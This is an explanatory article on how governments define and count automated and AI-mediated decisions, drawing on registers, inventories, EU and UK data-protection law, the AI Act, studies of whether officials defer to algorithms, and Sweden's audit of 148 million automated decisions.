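# What counts as an AI-mediated decision, and how governments have tried to count them

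## What has to be settled before automated decisions can be counted

Public authorities use software, generally called automated decision systems, to make decisions about people and organisations or to help officials make them. These systems may apply fixed rules that people wrote, or they may use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past data. Tax offices, welfare agencies, immigration services and police forces all have them. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch government's finances, says algorithms make millions of decisions in the country every month.

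An AI-mediated decision is one that an AI system makes or influences. In a fully automated decision, no human takes part in the individual case. More often, an official decides after seeing a score, recommendation or summary that software produced. Official counts differ a good deal in how much influence the system must have for a decision to be included.

For years hardly anyone outside the agencies knew which systems they ran. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a study of automation in European migration and asylum offices, Palmiotto (2024) observes that the public mostly learns of a system after it has done harm. Two scandals illustrate this. In the Netherlands, officials used a risk score to select childcare-benefit claims for scrutiny, and the accusations that followed drove thousands of families into debt and led to the removal of more than a thousand children from their homes. The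 government resigned over the affair in 2021, although Palmiotto notes that the algorithm had not made the decisions itself. In Australia, under the scheme known as Robodebt, the welfare agency averaged people's yearly income across fortnights, compared the result with what they had declared, and billed them for any apparent overpayment. The government used this unlawful method to demand at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

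Governments have since tried to find out which systems they are running, mostly through registers, inventories and impact assessments. A register is a public list of algorithms or AI systems, with a description of each, where outsiders such as claimants, journalists and lawyers can look up what an authority uses. In Britain, departments fill in a standard template for each tool, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which tools need a record.

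An inventory is a periodic report in which agencies list their systems for a central body, which can use it to supervise them. American federal agencies must submit one at least once a year to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB set out the current rules in an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, and also requires agencies to post a public version of their inventories.

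An impact assessment covers one system. Officials review how the system might affect people, usually before they switch it on, while they can still add safeguards or cancel it. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to publish the results, so the assessments serve as a list of systems too.

### One office, seven answers

A hypothetical benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. A rule engine, a program that checks each claim against conditions people wrote, approves 7,000 of them with no human involved. A machine-learning model gives the other 3,000 risk scores and ranks them by score, and officers decide them. A language model, software that generates text, drafts the letters.

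Real offices work in much the same way. Palmiotto reports that Norway's Directorate of Immigration fully automates decisions on family-immigration and citizenship applications only when they are approved, and caseworkers assess the rest. The British energy department issues some energy-bill rebates automatically, without households having to act, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in Government blog.

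Suppose someone now asks the benefits office how much it has automated.

| What the question covers | What the office reports |
|---|---|
| Systems used in handling claims | 3 |
| AI systems | 2 |
| "High-impact" AI systems | 1 or 0 |
| Decision processes with some automation | 1 |
| Fully automated decisions | 7,000 |
| Fully automated decisions made by AI | 0 |
| Decisions influenced by AI | 3,000 |

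All of these answers are honest. The office's answer depends on what unit the designers chose to count, which technology they covered, how much influence it had to have on a decision, and which bodies they required to respond.

### The unit of count

Most registers and inventories list systems or something close to them. The UK keeps one record per "tool", and its government accepts that a tool may combine several models. The benefits office could therefore describe its rule engine, risk score and letter-drafter as a single claims platform and file one record instead of three.

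OMB asks agencies for use cases, meaning the purposes for which they use AI. If the office also began using its language model to summarise claimants' medical reports, it would have one more use case but the same number of systems. Counting use cases is more informative here, because a summary that an officer relies on matters far more to the claimant than the wording of a letter. A count of decision processes is coarser, since the office has only one, the handling of benefit claims, however many programs it adds.

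None of these units measures how many decisions are made. If claims doubled, the office would still have three systems, and a program that handles ten cases a year takes up one line, the same as a program that handles a million. Only a count of individual decisions, of the kind that exists for Sweden, shows the volume.

A count of decisions gives a parking fine the same weight as a refusal of asylum. It is also unclear where one decision ends and the next begins. If the rule engine rechecked its 7,000 awards every month, the office could report another 84,000 automated decisions a year even if every award stayed the same.

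### The technology covered

Many counts of AI leave out the rule engine, which does most of the office's work. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes rules written by people. OMB likewise excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from human-defined rules. Under these definitions, none of the office's 7,000 fully automated decisions was made by AI, so an inventory of AI would omit the part of the office's work in which no human looks at the case.

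The line between rule-based software and AI is not sharp. The European Commission counts some expert systems as AI. These programs draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded, and the Commission's example is early software for medical diagnosis. A sufficiently elaborate rule engine might therefore qualify.

The Commission excludes simple prediction systems, meaning those that predict no better than a basic statistical rule, such as always forecasting the historical average. OMB tells agencies that no system is too simple to qualify as AI. If the office's risk score is very crude, it could count as AI under OMB's guidance but not the Commission's, so a European return would list one AI system and an American return would list two.

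Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system counts if it replaces or assists human judgment, whether it uses fixed rules or machine learning. A system that only applies straightforward criteria from a law or regulation does not count. The guide gives the example of a program that limits eligibility to people aged 18 or over because the regulation does.

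All 7,000 of the benefits office's approvals could fall out of scope if the rule engine checks only the age, residence and income limits set by the statute. If officials used their own judgment to write some of the rules, such as what counts as sufficient evidence of residence, the approvals are in scope.

An inventory confined to AI would have missed Robodebt, which used no machine learning, only arithmetic applied to the wrong figures on a very large scale. Even under the Canadian test, a defender of the scheme could have argued that it was exempt as an automated calculation. The Netherlands Court of Audit avoided this problem in 2022 by auditing simple and complex algorithms together, including one that awards housing benefit partly automatically. There are still reasons to leave out fixed rules, since offices have used them for decades, they are easier to inspect than a learned model,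 and a list that included every spreadsheet formula would be useless.

### The influence threshold

Many programs fall somewhere between deciding alone and merely storing a file. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) distinguish six roles in *The Inscrutable Code?*, a study of automated government in the United Kingdom. A program may lay out options for an official, recommend a single outcome, carry out an outcome unless the official steps in, hand the decision over to an official, replace the official's decision with another, or handle the whole case alone. They treat all six as automated decision-making because they see no simple binary between human and machine decisions. The office's rule engine handles 7,000 cases alone, while its risk score does something closer to recommending an outcome.

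A count needs an influence threshold, which is a cut-off somewhere along this range. Canada sets a low threshold that includes any system that gives an officer a score, a summary or other information during the decision, even if the officer makes the final decision. The UK government requires "significant influence", but includes tools that do triage or scoring within a wider process.

From 2015 to 2020, Britain's Home Office used a triage tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised some applicants more closely as a result. Palmiotto recounts that when campaigners challenged the tool in court, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. That argument would have kept it off any list limited to systems that make the final decision.

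OMB's threshold for "high-impact" AI, which replaced an earlier one, is the hardest of these to meet. AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that AI used to decide on benefits or detect benefit fraud is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency official may still conclude in writing that a particular use is not high-impact, and the agency must ordinarily publish a summary of that conclusion.

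Guidance on federal recruitment shows most clearly how the same software can fall on either side. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), writing as director of the government's personnel office, tells agencies to ask what actually supplies the justification for a decision. The AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official goes through the underlying record and reaches an independent conclusion, but it is one if officials in practice ratify the output, whatever review step exists on paper. By the same reasoning, the benefits office could have one high-impact system or none with the same code, depending on how its officers handle the 3,000 files. The agency making this judgment is also the one that would have to meet the extra requirements.

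The letter-drafter rarely meets any threshold. It is used after the decision, and the Government of Canada lists drafting documents among the activities out of scope. The UK government excludes tools that generate emails or fill in internal paperwork, but includes a language model that summarises public submissions for officials who will act on the summary. OMB's rules appear to require the office to report the drafter as AI, whether or not it is high-impact. The office might not have to report it if it bought the drafter as a feature of its office software, because OMB's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

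### The bodies covered

All of this assumes that the office is required to report. In Britain, the duty to publish applies to central government departments and to public bodies that serve or regularly deal with the public. The standard is only a recommendation for local councils, so a benefits office run by a council could lawfully report nothing. In the United States, the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, and the Defense Department does not have to list its individual use cases.

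Canada's directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects tax and pays child benefit. It also excludes systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020, including many rule engines, until they are significantly modified.

### Two ratios and a missing denominator

Totals from offices of different sizes are hard to compare, so it helps to turn them into ratios. The automated share is the number of fully automated decisions divided by all decisions:

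7,000 ÷ 10,000 = 70%

The override rate is the share of cases with a machine recommendation in which the human decides otherwise. A ranking is not yet a recommendation, so suppose the office treats every score above a set level as advice to refuse and every score below it as advice to approve. If officers depart from that advice in 60 cases, the rate is:

60 ÷ 3,000 = 2%

The rule engine only approves, so the 70% of decisions that the office has automated include no refusals, which are the decisions people appeal. The 2% override rate is equally consistent with officers studying every file and finding the score nearly always right, or accepting the score without studying the file.

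A change in the automated share can also change the override rate. Suppose the office lets the rule engine approve another 2,000 easy claims, and all 60 disagreements fall among the 1,000 claims that officers still decide. The automated share rises to 90% and the override rate to 6%. Judged by the override rate alone, the officers would seem more independent, although they now decide a third as many cases.

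The office can calculate both ratios from its own files if it records what the score advised and what the officer did. Completeness, the share of all systems or decisions within a register's scope that appear in it, is harder to measure. If the rules cover all three of the office's systems and the office lists two, completeness is two thirds, but that is easy to calculate only because the office is invented and the true number is known. A reader of a real register would see the two entries and couldn't tell that a third was missing. To learn the true number, someone would have to search every agency's software, contracts and working practices and apply the definition to each item. No government in these examples has a central list of such items to check against.

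Governments instead rely on self-classification, in which the agency that uses a system decides whether it must report the system. Data in Government describes how British organisations map their own tools and judge which are in scope. According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an entry on the OECD's AI policy site, the government kept its promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for all in-scope tools that departments had identified by March of that year. But a department that publishes records for every in-scope tool it has identified may still be using others it missed.

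People outside government can establish a minimum count of the automated systems it uses. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards report that British government has used "at least fifty-five", a figure they take from a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. If a system on such a list ought to be in the official register but isn't, the official register is incomplete, though this doesn't show how many systems are missing.

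## European law: when a score counts as the decision and when a human signature changes that

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, whether a decision is lawful can depend on how much influence a machine had over it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation can avoid Article 22 by having a person take part in each case. Judges and regulators have therefore had to decide how much that person must do, and anyone who sets an influence threshold for a register faces much the same problem.

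### Article 22 part by part

The leading ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the company involved. In it, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, divided Article 22 into three conditions, all of which must hold.

There must first be a decision. The regulation does not define the word, but the CJEU reads it broadly enough to cover any act that significantly affects a person, whether or not it changes their legal position. The decision must also be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health, finances or reliability. Two examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without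 human intervention.

On its wording, Article 22 applies whether or not the software learns from data. It therefore covers the 7,000 approvals that the rule engine issues in the hypothetical benefits office, though an inventory limited to AI would leave those approvals out. It does not cover the 3,000 claims that go to officers with a risk score, provided the officers really decide them.

The CJEU treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the practice and lays down safeguards. A benefits office would normally rely on national law. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the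 outcome.

### Why the credit score was the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders how creditworthy consumers are. It places each person in a group of people with similar characteristics and uses this to predict whether they will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

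The Home Office had defended its visa triage tool in a similar way. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, lost, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that the score could itself count as the decision. The concept of a decision was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and the calculation was plainly automated profiling. The score significantly affected OQ because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

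The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have made no automated decision and would not have to explain to OQ the logic behind her score. The lender might have to explain it but could not, because lenders generally do not have that information. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work and describing the score as only preparation. Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, since the relevant provision regulated how companies use scores, not how they produce them.

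The result depends on a finding of fact about what banks do, according to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional-law site. If one bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores and another refuses 600, the score looks like the decision at the first bank, but it is much harder to say at the second. The CJEU set no percentage threshold. SCHUFA couldn't settle the matter from its own files, because it would need to know how each of its customers had treated the applicants. Anyone trying to count automated credit decisions would need the same information.

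It isn't clear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. Officers in the benefits office depart from the score's advice in 2% of cases, which seems to fit the phrase "almost all cases". If the risk score therefore counts as the decision, the office makes 10,000 fully automated decisions a year, not 7,000. But the argument about a gap in protection doesn't apply here, because the office holds both the score and the duty to explain it. Neither the 2% figure nor the phrase "draws strongly" distinguishes careful agreement from rubber-stamping.

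### What the person can find out

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a company must explain. That question came up in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, her credit score was in fact good.

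According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company need not hand over its algorithm. It must explain the procedure and principles it applied, and closed proceedings are possible if it claims trade secrecy, according to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Telling the customer how different data about her would have changed the result might satisfy the duty, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

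These rights help one person at a time, and only if that person suspects that a machine was involved. The largest Article 22 case so far was against Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, it began when 171 French drivers complained, through a human rights group, about how Uber had treated them between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch data protection authority found that the company had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some where the ratings stayed low. The €825 million fine is the second largest ever under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. Article 22 does not require anyone to report to a central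 body how many such decisions they make, so regulators rely heavily on complaints like these.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator, quoted on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions, though restrictions remain, chiefly for sensitive data such as health records.

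Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, interprets this phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO expects the human to review the decision, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority and ability to change the result. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in its decisions.

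Occasional spot checks are not enough either, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. If the benefits office reviewed one in twenty of its 7,000 approvals, the other 6,650 would still be solely automated. The ICO contrasts this with a clocking-in system that flags an employee's lateness, where the human involvement is meaningful if a manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

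The British test depends on how the officer works, while the CJEU considered how often the outcome follows the score. In 2019 the ICO was already warning that reviewers who routinely agree with a system, and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, may be making solely automated decisions, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019).

The ICO departs from the wording of Article 22 on rule engines. It says that a system must evaluate or analyse personal information before its output counts as a decision. If a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, a program that rejects the others makes no decision, because a human has already made it. A benefits rule is more complicated, and the ICO does count a system that assesses entitlement by profiling. Still, the benefits office could argue that its rule engine makes no decisions. Its total of solely automated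 decisions in Britain would then be 0 or 3,000, depending on how attentively the officers read the files, while in the EU the same office might have 7,000 or 10,000.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft for consultation that will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code still seemed to be forthcoming in November 2026, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) included an article on what to expect from it.

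Organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO gathered evidence from about 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making solely automated hiring decisions. The legal publisher Chambers quotes its conclusion that these employers need more safeguards than they seem to have. The ICO (2026) also reported, in a draft impact assessment of May 2026, that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The group of 30 employers is small, and nobody has measured how common the mistake is in government.

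### The AI Act's exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates systems, while the GDPR regulates decisions, regardless of who makes them or what software they use. The AI Act is the only one of these laws that will produce a list of systems. It classes a system as high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as public benefits, credit scoring, recruitment, policing and migration. The company or agency that supplies a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must meet many requirements.

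Article 6(3) lets some of these systems out. A system on the annex's list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The text appears with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

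- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a human has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The fourth item resembles SCHUFA's losing argument that a score is only preparation for someone else's decision. But it cannot exempt a credit score, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The benefits office's risk score is high-risk for the same reason, however independent its officers are. A language model that summarises claimants' medical reports is a harder case. Its supplier could call it preparatory, but the summary may influence an officer who reads nothing else more than any score would.

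Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, so this is still self-classification, but by the supplier instead of the agency. A provider must document its assessment and show it to the national authorities on request, but it doesn't need prior approval. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples, but they were still unfinished in July, when the law firm Paul Weiss reported on a new draft.

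### The register that the Act will create

Article 71 requires the Commission to run an EU-wide database of these systems, and Article 49 determines who must enter what.

| Who registers | What they enter | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Purpose, inputs, operating logic, status, countries, instructions for use | The public |
| Provider claiming the Article 6(3) exemption | Purpose, status, the condition relied on | The public |
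| Public authority using a high-risk system | Link to the provider's entry, summaries of impact assessments | The public |
| Any of these, for policing, migration, asylum or border control | A shorter set of details | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| Provider or user of a system in critical infrastructure | Registration at national level | Outside the EU database |

Private companies that only use a system do not register. If 200 banks bought the same credit-scoring product, the database would contain only the provider's entry, whereas 200 town councils using the same benefits tool would each add an entry to the provider's. The database will therefore be much more useful for measuring how widely governments use a product than how widely banks do. It has no field for how many people a system has assessed or how often officials changed its result.

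The closed section covers some of the systems that have caused the most concern. An EU country that used a tool like the Home Office's visa triage would register it there, where the public could not see the entry. Even the authorities with access would find no description of the tool's operating logic or summary of its effects on fundamental rights.

The EU changed the scheme before it had properly started. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps registration, describing it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it deletes two fields from the entry: the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and the list of countries where it is available. Outsiders will be able to see that a provider ticked "preparatory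 task", but not the provider's reasoning. And because public authorities register only high-risk systems, the entry will not show who uses an exempt system or in which country.

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as safety components, from 2 August 2028. Article 49, which covers registration, is not in the postponed sections of the Act, but it depends on the classification rules in Article 6, which were postponed. In practice, it seems that nobody has to register a system as high-risk, or as exempt from being high-risk, before December 2027.

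Even then the list will be far from complete at first, because the Act does not apply to a high-risk system already on the market at that date unless its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but an unchanged system at a private bank could stay off the list indefinitely. A jump in entries in 2030 may therefore come from old government systems being registered, without any increase in their use.

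### How often officials change the machine's answer

Records from two countries suggest that officials seldom change what the software proposes, although all these rules assume that a human in the process makes a difference.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The reasons offered included lack of time and fear of trouble with superiors. The Polish government abandoned the system after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

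In Spain, police officers use VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. They fill in a questionnaire, the software scores the risk of further violence, and the score guides how much protection she receives. Officers can raise the score if they think it is too low. The auditing organisation Eticas found in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases.

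A lawyer could use these figures to argue that, under the reasoning in SCHUFA, both systems were making the decisions. But the figures don't show that the clerks and officers were careless. To judge whether people were right to agree with a system, researchers need to know when it is wrong, and they can design experiments in which they do.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending choices, some with advice from a fair AI system and others with advice from a discriminatory one. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study identified a need for guidance on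 when to override the AI. The participants worked in the relevant professions, looked at each case and were free to disagree with the AI, so they would have met several of the ICO's criteria.

Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 people screened job candidates with a simulated AI system. Without the system, or with a neutral one, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The stakes were low, and people who had to answer for a real appointment might have been more careful.

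Other experimenters have found less deference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people), although in the second they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whatever its source. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither greater deference to the algorithm nor a preference for advice that matched a stereotype, but it took place shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, when Dutch officials had particular reason to be wary. People may therefore trust a machine no more than they trust a colleague, but that does not mean they can spot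 its mistakes.

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 does, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human's contribution to be meaningful.

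Green's first objection is that the policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they do badly. His second is that if such oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives agencies and suppliers a reason to go ahead with software they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the official who signed is blamed, though they may have had little chance of catching the error, while those who chose the system avoid blame.

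He would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. The ICO's criteria partly meet this standard because they cover reviewers' training and authority, but an organisation can satisfy them without testing whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

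In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show workers some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with what the scores should have been. It found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

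Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They calculated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation would have been 20 percentage points if the algorithm had decided alone, compared with 9 when workers made the decisions.

This is stronger evidence than a laboratory task, because the workers were doing their ordinary jobs and did not know the scores were faulty. They also knew what the caller had told them, so they could judge a case without the score. An officer who sees only a number and a button to confirm it cannot do that. The evidence comes from one county and one tool, though, and the workers reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

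Given this evidence, Green's case holds only in a narrower form. Officials can correct a machine when they have time, independent information and the authority to disagree, so it is too strong to say that human oversight fails in general. But a law that depends only on whether a human took part cannot distinguish Allegheny from the Polish job centres. An agency could find out which of the two it resembles by giving its staff some cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

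## Sweden and the EU moderation database: counting individual decisions

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires anyone to count the decisions machines make. Sweden's national audit office counted them once, for central government. Since 2023 another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has required online platforms to file a public record each time they remove or restrict a user's content. The Swedish audit and the DSA records both count individual decisions.

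### 148 million decisions by 13 agencies

The Swedish figures come from *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), an audit of automated decision-making in central government by the national audit office, Riksrevisionen. It found that 13 agencies made about 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019, none of them made by AI. Of these, 137 million (93%) went through one of 112 processes in which the agency's software could issue a decision alone. The software did so in 121 million cases (82% of the total).

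Nobody had a list of agencies that automated decisions, so the auditors had to find them. They picked out about 70 agencies that handle many cases and searched their annual reports, websites and budget documents for signs of automation. They then questioned 20, and 14 said they made automated decisions. One of the 14, the National Archives, did not return the questionnaire, which left 13. Riksrevisionen accepts that it may have missed others, and its survey did not cover local councils.

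The agencies supplied the numbers themselves. They do not normally total their decisions, so the 148 million and any percentage calculated from it are partly guesswork. Riksrevisionen also asked for ten years of figures on costs and staffing, but did not use the answers because they were too uncertain and hard to compare.

Riksrevisionen counts a decision as automated when a machine makes it without any official taking part. The audit leaves out decision support, where software prepares the material and an officer decides. This influence threshold is close to the "solely automated" test in European law, so it would again exclude the benefits office's 3,000 risk-scored claims.

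Riksrevisionen made one exception, for an automated process at the Swedish Council for Higher Education. The process prepares the basis for decisions that universities formally make, but Riksrevisionen judged it equivalent to a decision process and included it.

### When the software passes a case to an officer

The automated processes mostly work the same way. The software runs a series of checks on an application and issues a decision if the application passes them all. If the application fails a check, the case goes to an officer, who may decide it personally. The officer may instead fix the problem and return the case to the software, which repeats the checks and issues the decision.

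A returned case is hard to classify because an officer has worked on it but the software has decided it. The Swedish Transport Agency separates these cases from fully automated ones when it checks the quality of its work. An agency that counted both as automated would report a higher automated total for the same cases.

Officers do not necessarily examine in full the cases they decide. At the Social Insurance Agency, officers working on parental benefit are supposed to do only the tasks the software assigns them. If they suspect some other error, they are supposed to leave it and trust the software to stop the case again. This applies even to common errors that nobody has programmed the software to check for. Some officers told the auditors that they found it hard to trust the system, and they repeated some of its work.

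About 16 million decisions went through automated processes but were not fully automated. In some of them, a person may have done no more than correct one detail.

### Why the average is lower than the total

Riksrevisionen also reports an average automation rate of 69% across the processes, and infers that officers decide just under a third of all cases. That inference does not fit its own totals, in which 121 million of 137 million decisions (88%) are fully automated, leaving about 12% to officers.

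The likely explanation is that the 69% figure weights every process equally. Suppose one process handles 9 million cases and automates 95% of them, while another handles 100,000 and automates 20%. The average of the two rates is 57.5%, but software decides 94% of all cases. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how likely software is to decide a person's case.

The Social Insurance Agency, the Tax Agency and the Transport Agency made 80% of the automated decisions counted in Sweden. They used 46 processes, which averaged about 2.1 million decisions each. The other 66 processes averaged fewer than 400,000.

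The choice of unit also affects how fast automation seems to have grown. Agencies automated 13 of the processes before 2000 and at least 97 afterwards, so a register of processes would have shown a more than eightfold increase. But the oldest processes generally handle the most decisions, so the number of automated decisions probably grew by a smaller factor.

### Parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits

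The auditors examined one process closely at each of the three big agencies.

| Process | Decisions in 2019 | Fully automated | Later checks on fully automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% | Suspended in mid-2020 |
| Personal income tax | 6.7 million | About 90% | A small sample that omits returns approved unchanged |
| Learner's permits for drivers | 353,000 | 56% | None since 2018 |

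The parental benefit software checks things such as the parent's income, insurance status and right to claim for that child. It can approve a claim but never refuses one, even in part. The learner's-permit software compares applications with the road traffic register and police records of crimes and suspicions. It can approve a complete application or dismiss an incomplete one, but here too, only officers issue refusals.

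The Transport Agency believes that a 2018 law allows it to automate refusals, and Riksrevisionen advised it to consider automating more permit decisions. If the agency had automated all its permit decisions in 2019, the national share of decisions that were fully automated would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points, but for the first time people would have been refused a permit without an official looking at the case.

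### Nobody was checking much

The Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) concluded that automation had made decisions faster without raising administrative costs, and that people in similar situations were more likely to get the same treatment. Its main criticism concerned whether the decisions were correct. *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the English summary of the audit, describes "far too limited follow-up of the correctness of automated decisions".

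The Social Insurance Agency included automated decisions in its internal checks until June 2020, then dropped them in favour of targeted checks, which it had still not introduced in October. The Transport Agency stopped sampling fully automated permits in 2018, saying it had never found an error in them. The Tax Agency relied mainly on testing its software before each tax season.

Testing whether software applies the rules as intended does not reveal whether applicants have told the truth. In 2016 the Social Insurance Agency checked 1,000 randomly chosen parental-benefit cases for payments covering days when the parent had worked. It found mistakes in 10% of the cases, affecting 2% of the days paid. The errors came from what parents had reported, some of it deliberately false. All three agencies said they had found no programming errors in the audited processes, but a substantial number of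 payments could still be wrong.

Twelve of the 13 agencies had found wrong decisions in their automated processes. They often learned of these errors from complaints or from officers who noticed them, and only slightly more often from their own reviews. Complaints are a poor substitute for checking because someone who wrongly receives money has little reason to report it. Only seven agencies told people that software decides some cases.

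In the survey, ten agencies said they reviewed past decisions at random, but the auditors found much less checking when they interviewed staff at three agencies. The three processes they examined accounted for only about 8 million of the 121 million automated decisions, so it is largely unknown how many of the rest were correct.

### The zero for AI

All 13 agencies made their automated decisions with software that follows fixed rules, so an inventory limited to AI would have omitted all 121 million decisions.

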